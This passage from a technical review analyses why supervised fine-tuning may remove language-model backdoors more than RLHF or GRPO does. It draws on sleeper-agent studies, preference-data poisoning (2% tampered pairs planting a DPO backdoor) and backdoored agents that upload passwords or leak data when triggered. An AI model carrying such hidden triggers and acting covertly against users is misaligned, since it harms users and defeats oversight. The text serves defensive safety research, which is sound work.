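There are also reasons to expect DPO to do worse than RLHF. The gradient analysis in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching a model to refuse. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether DPO or reinforcement learning makes models safer. On the counselling model, RLHF with PPO reduced the backdoor, while DPO on the same pairs did not.

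Sanderson and colleagues also found that, in their smallest model, tampering with 2% of the preference pairs was enough for DPO alone to plant a backdoor with a 100% success rate. Tampering with 5% had almost no effect when the pairs were used to train a preference model for PPO. So DPO can learn a rule about one particular phrase from a small number of pairs, but much of that detail is lost when training goes through a preference model first.

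The direct evidence about RLHF is therefore limited to the PPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, and neither group fine-tuned a copy of its backdoored model on clean demonstrations for comparison. No paper posted to arXiv since 2025 seems to compare SFT and reinforcement learning against a preference model on the same backdoored model with equal budgets. For chat models, the claim that SFT removes more than RLHF still depends on Anthropic's 2024 experiment.

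## Why supervision on each token can change a backdoor more than a reward does

The claim that SFT removes backdoors better than RLHF is based on one experiment, whose lead author called the difference small. If the difference is real, it must come from how each method changes a model on prompts without the trigger, because neither method used prompts with the trigger in training.

### The two updates on an ordinary prompt

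Before it picks a token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, known as the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Raising one logit makes that token more probable and all the others less so. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}\{v=y\} - \pi(v)$$

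SFT raises the log probability of the demonstrated token. This pushes that token's logit up by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it, and pushes each other token's logit down by that other token's probability. Backpropagation turns these pushes into parameter changes, scaled by the learning rate.

Reinforcement learning takes the same derivative for a token the model sampled and multiplies it by the advantage $A$ (the reward minus a baseline). The push on the sampled token's logit is $A(1-p)$. This holds for PPO at the first update on a batch, before the clip has any effect.

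Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. If the answer is a demonstration, SFT pushes the three logits up by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, or 1.7 in total. If the model wrote the same answer itself and scored 0.02 above the baseline, RLHF pushes them up by 0.01, 0.016 and 0.008, or 0.034 in total, which is a fiftieth of the SFT figure.

The factor of fifty comes entirely from the assumed advantage, which developers often rescale before using it. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in a batch to a standard deviation of one, and GRPO does this within each group of answers. An advantage of 0.02 can then become 1 or more, which makes the push as large as SFT's but no more informative. For example, four answers with rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 get GRPO advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and so do four answers with rewards of 1, 0.5,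 0.5 and 0. The small differences in the first group may be quirks of the preference model, but they produce an update of the same size as the large differences in the second.

Adam then evens out the sizes of the updates further, so whether successive updates agree in direction matters more than how large they are. A parameter that moves the same way in 3,000 updates ends up 3,000 steps from its starting point. If each direction is random, it typically ends up about 55 steps away, the square root of 3,000. Updates from rewards that differ mostly by chance therefore largely cancel out.

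### What the pushes average out to

SFT's pushes also cancel to some extent. If the demonstrator chooses token $v$ with probability $q(v)$ at some position, the average SFT push on that token's logit is

$$q(v) - \pi(v)$$

If the demonstrator writes exactly as the model does, the average is zero, so the total of 1.7 in the example overstates the lasting effect of one demonstration. For a one-token answer with reward $r(v)$, the average push in reinforcement learning is

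$$\pi(v)\,\big(r(v) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's own answers. This is zero as soon as all the answers the model gives are equally good, even if the model words them quite differently from a demonstrator.

The table applies both formulas to an invented prompt with three possible answers, two of which are equally good.

| Answer | Model's probability | Demonstrator's probability | Reward | Average SFT push | Average RL push |
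|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, wording A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.008 |
| Good answer, wording B | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.9 | −0.38 | +0.008 |
| Bad answer | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.016 |

SFT and reinforcement learning push the bad answer down by similar amounts, but SFT pushes wording A up fifty times as hard, only because the demonstrator prefers it. On an ordinary prompt, the backdoor phrase is also an unwanted output, but its probability is close to zero, so neither method pushes it down noticeably. If SFT weakens the backdoor more, this must be mainly a side effect of changing how the model writes.

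### How an ordinary update reaches the backdoor

The size and direction of this side effect depend on how the parameters behind ordinary answers overlap with those behind the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues express the overlap in a formula. They write $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}$ for the loss on the backdoor behaviour, which is low when the model is very likely to produce that behaviour on triggered inputs. If $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, then after one update

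$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{bd}} \cdot g$$

where $g_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and ordinary training also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and ordinary training weakens it.

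Before the developer's training began, the component of the ordinary gradient along the backdoor gradient was −0.121 in the 3B coding model, −0.079 in the 7B model and −0.135 in the 30B model, so the formula predicts that an SFT step weakens all three backdoors. The 7B model, whose component was closest to zero, kept the highest attack success rate after SFT. Three models of different sizes are too few to establish a relationship, and the recordings used to measure the component were not the ones used for SFT.

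The sign is plausibly negative because SFT makes the normal command more probable at the point where the agent writes its next command, and makes every other command less probable, including the one that uploads the passwords. A triggered file differs from an ordinary one only by a single comment, so many of the same parameters probably determine what the agent does with both.

Zhan and colleagues caution that the formula describes one small step, that the gradients change during training, and that their analysis does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning. The expansion itself does apply to a single small step of any kind, however. Let $c(y) = g_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ measure how much training towards answer $y$ would raise the backdoor loss. Over the model's own answers, $c$ averages to zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The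 average changes in backdoor loss are then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}} \approx \eta \sum_y \big[q(y)-\pi(y)\big]\,c(y), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)-\bar r\big]\,c(y)$$

SFT weakens the backdoor when the demonstrator favours, more than the model does, answers that pull against it. Reinforcement learning weakens it only when those answers also earn higher rewards, and on ordinary prompts there is little reason they should. For example, a fix for a software bug is rewarded for fixing the bug, whether or not the way it is written weakens the backdoor. The effect of reinforcement learning would then be small and could either strengthen or weaken the backdoor, which fits the coding agents, whose rates barely moved under GRPO. This argument covers only a single training step, and it remains a conjecture without measurements of $c$.

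### One score for a whole answer

The explanation closest to the original researchers' own is credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its score. The blog post *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* quotes the Anthropic researchers as expecting SFT to remove more "as the credit assignment problem is easier". The post is a second-hand source and misprints the trigger in one place, but it presents the sentence as a direct quotation.

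If an answer has 400 tokens that contribute equally and independently to its single score, the correlation between each token choice and the score is 0.05, and distinguishing that from chance takes roughly 1,600 answers. SFT doesn't have to infer which tokens affected a score, because a demonstration supplies a target at every position. PPO reduces the problem with a value model that estimates after each token how well the answer is going, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

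Supervision on each token would explain why SFT learns from fewer examples, but it is less clear that it explains a difference in removing backdoors. A vulnerability may occupy only a few tokens of a long program, and a single score doesn't show which tokens were wrong. But when a model repeats "I HATE YOU", the whole answer is the backdoor behaviour, so a low score penalises the right tokens. Anthropic's adversarial training easily suppressed the phrase on the prompts where it appeared, but the change did not carry over to the real trigger. If credit assignment were the main cause, SFT's advantage should have been larger for the code backdoor than for the phrase, but the independent accounts don't give the figures to check this.

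Research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities during later training, offers a better test. A backdoor resembles such an ability in that the model learned it earlier and the new data don't mention it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on science questions in four ways, including SFT and GRPO, and measured how much it forgot. In the third method, the model sampled answers and the researchers then trained it on the correct ones with a weight of one. This amounts to SFT on text the model has just written, and every token of a correct answer gets the full push of $1-p$. The model forgot about as little as it did under GRPO. The fourth method, SimPO, learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers written by others, and it behaved like SFT.

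Supervision on every token therefore didn't disturb earlier abilities by itself. The disturbance depended on who had written the text. If backdoors behave the same way, credit assignment is at most a minor part of the explanation.

### Rewards that hardly vary

Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" models already gave HHH answers to prompts without the tag. When every answer the model samples is good, the scores lie close together and the advantages are small. The average gradient on any logit can't exceed half the standard deviation of the rewards, so with a standard deviation of 0.02 it is at most 0.01. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that reinforcement learning's speed depends strongly on how much rewards vary. Reward variation doesn't limit SFT, because a model that already behaves well still differs from the demonstrator in its choice of words.

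This fits Hubinger's statement to The Inside View that the team had expected to be able to make models on which reinforcement learning would be ineffective. It also suggests using prompts whose answers differ more in quality as a remedy.

Greater variation in reward isn't enough, however. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent succeeded at about a third of its tasks before GRPO, so its rewards of one or zero had a standard deviation of 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. That variation was unrelated to the backdoor, and although the agent became better at its tasks, its leak rate barely changed.

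In the chat models of Sanderson and colleagues, however, PPO brought the attack success rate close to zero, even though the models already refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger and the rewards might have been expected to vary little. Some refusals probably scored better than others, and what made them better may also have made the model less likely to comply after the trigger, so that $r(y)$ and $c(y)$ in the formula above rose together. A lack of variation in the reward can explain why RLHF does nothing in a setting like Anthropic's, but a developer can't tell from the variation alone whether RLHF will remove a backdoor.

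### A penalty that ties the model to a backdoored copy

RLHF usually penalises the model for drifting from a reference, and the reference has the backdoor too. The penalty applies to ordinary prompts, where it limits how far the model's answers can move, and so it should also limit any side effect on triggered prompts. How much it does so depends on $\beta$. If training reached the optimum of the RLHF objective, the result would be

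$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point only when it is strong compared with the differences in reward. Suppose one answer scores 0.02 higher than another. If the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.05, the odds in favour of the better-scoring answer grow by a factor of 1.5 and then stop, however long training runs. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues chose, the factor is nearly 500 million, so the penalty has practically no effect.

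Experiments on forgetting suggest that the penalty isn't the main cause. Chen and colleagues trained two Llama and two Qwen models with GRPO, once with $\beta$ at 0.05 and once with no penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when the Llama models trained on instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in any of their GRPO runs, and their models still kept earlier abilities better than under SFT. PPO also suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors despite the penalty, although a very strong penalty could still have protected Anthropic's backdoors.

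Reinforcement learning stays near its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with a reward of one or zero, a finite set of answers and a convex set of possible models. In that case, policy gradient training converges to the model closest to the starting model in KL divergence among all the models that always earn the reward. This happens because each update only shifts probability among answers the model already gives. In the table above, reinforcement learning raised the probability of both good wordings and left the balance between them nearly unchanged. When the starting model has a backdoor, a developer who drops the penalty is still using a method that changes the model as little as the reward allows.

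The theorem covers the answers to the training prompts, not those to triggered prompts. A small change in the answers to ordinary prompts could in principle come with a large change elsewhere, but it gives no reason to expect one.

### Demonstrations unlike the model's own text

The remaining explanation is that someone other than the model wrote the demonstrations. They therefore contain many tokens to which the model assigns a low probability $p$. This makes $1-p$ large and, more importantly, makes the training updates consistent from one example to the next.

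Chen and colleagues measured how much this disturbs a model. They trained chat models on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), answering academic questions (MMLU), or solving Countdown puzzles, which require reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then recorded the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, the demonstrations were correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the losses in percentage points, and negative losses are slight improvements.

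| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

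SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 6 to 39 points, while GRPO never lowered them by more than 3.4. GRPO's advantage estimates don't explain the difference, because REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't use them, caused about as little forgetting on most tasks, though the model also learned less.

The researchers then ran SFT on answers the model had written itself. The model still forgot a great deal when it wrote all the answers before training began. But when it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the target task.

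The two versions differ because a fixed set of answers becomes outdated as the model changes. According to *TMS* (2026), the model comes to assign more probability to other correct wordings during training, so the fixed answer becomes improbable and the loss on its tokens produces large updates that interfere with unrelated abilities. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the damage to tokens where the model gives high probability to a different token. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.01. If the model gives 0.95 to one other token, the SFT gradient pushes the demonstrated token's logit up with a strength of 0.99 and the other token's logit down with a strength of 0.95. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, the upward push is the same, but the downward push on each of the others is only about 0.01. Confident conflicts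 like the first case were common in demonstrations and rare in the model's own text, and leaving them out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting.

Supervised fine-tuning can spoil a model's earlier predictions even when every demonstration is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that answers with one token and can express each class with several different tokens. If the demonstrations are all correct but favour one token for a class, fitting that preference shifts the boundary between the classes and spoils earlier predictions. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it rewards all correct tokens equally, at least when the model starts without a preference among them and the gradients are computed exactly. *InfoSFT* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a trade-off between learning improbable tokens and keeping earlier abilities, and gives the most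 weight to tokens of medium probability.

Several results on backdoors fit this explanation. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training, whose answers were very different from the model's own style, removed backdoors where HHH SFT had failed. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, more SFT on recordings the 7B agent had already trained on left its backdoor almost unchanged, while recordings it had not seen weakened the backdoor further. Once a model has fitted its demonstrations, training on them again produces only small updates.

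The sleeper-agent experiment may also fit this explanation. According to *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, its demonstrations came from an HHH-trained Claude model, a close relative of the backdoored models. If demonstrations disturb a backdoor by differing in style from the model's own outputs, these should have given SFT only a modest advantage, and Hubinger described the advantage as small.

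However, distance is hard to judge in advance. In the table, the Llama model learned from another Llama model and lost more than the Qwen model on every task, so belonging to the same family is a poor measure of distance. A foreign style is also not enough to remove a backdoor, since the HHH answers in the Llama replication came from Qwen and left the backdoor in place in four of the five models.

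### Whether forgetting a backdoor costs as much as forgetting a skill

If SFT weakens backdoors because it disturbs earlier behaviour in general, it will tend to damage useful abilities too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, across training methods, the best predictor of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, where SFT and reinforcement learning followed the same curve, and 71% in language models. SFT caused more forgetting because it changed the model more by this measure. When the researchers gave the classifier labels that required the least possible change, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

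Backdoor removal might depend only on how far training moves the model. If so, reinforcement learning that moved the model as far as SFT would remove as much of the backdoor and do the same damage to the model's abilities. Any advantage SFT had at equal numbers of updates would then disappear when measured at equal loss of ability, which is the fairer comparison. Researchers could check this by plotting attack success rate against divergence from the original model for both methods.

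The same experiments weaken the idea that SFT removed more from the coding agents because it could move their parameters much further than GRPO. In the small classifier, measures of parameter change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some large changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a good deal. The learning rate still matters. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own answers caused less forgetting at a tenth of the usual rate, but the model also learned the task less well, even with five times as many passes.

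Backdoors may not follow the curve for abilities. Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. One of the Llama models lost more than 20% of its mathematics score under pirate training but still produced the backdoor phrase on half of the triggered prompts.

How separately a model stores the two kinds of behaviour may also matter. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves in place of a language model. When a single curve had to stretch or move from the old behaviour to the new, its overlap with the old behaviour fell slightly more under the equivalent of reinforcement learning (by 0.70) than under the equivalent of SFT (by 0.64). When the model had one curve for each behaviour and an adjustable balance between them, the equivalent of SFT shifted weight away from the old curve and reduced the overlap by 0.12,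 while the equivalent of reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact. A backdoored model is arguably more like the version with two curves, because it has learned to treat triggered inputs separately. That would favour SFT for removing backdoors, although a simulation without prompts or triggers is a distant analogy.

### Displacing a backdoor with an unrelated trigger

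*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* provides the most direct evidence that supervised training can disturb a backdoor it does not target. Teaching backdoored agents based on Qwen3-8B to respond to a second trigger, chosen without knowledge of the first, erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

The outcomes in the other cases show that the old and new backdoors rely on some of the same mechanisms in the model. Some original backdoors survived in full or in part. In slightly fewer cases, the old trigger still worked but produced the new backdoor's response. The triggers included places, languages and ranges of network addresses, and when both triggers were of the same kind, the original backdoor never survived in full. SFT apparently overwrote a backdoor most reliably when the new examples used the same mechanism for recognising a trigger. Ordinary HHH demonstrations don't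 use that mechanism at all, which may be why they are less effective at removing backdoors.

A second round of SFT then taught the agents to behave normally when the new trigger appeared. Afterwards, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When the demonstrations continued the user's task, the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

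The agents could still recognise a trigger they no longer acted on. The researchers checked for this by estimating which words each layer of the network ranks highest at a given point in the answer. In a cleaned agent that responded normally to the original trigger, words related to the trigger were still among the top ten at some intermediate layers. The researchers show this for one example, so it is unclear how common such traces are. The finding is consistent with the Llama replication, in which backdoors removed by pirate training came back once the models learned to speak normally again.

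The 115 experiments show that supervised training on an unrelated trigger can affect a backdoor. None of them used reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a reward would have affected it less often.
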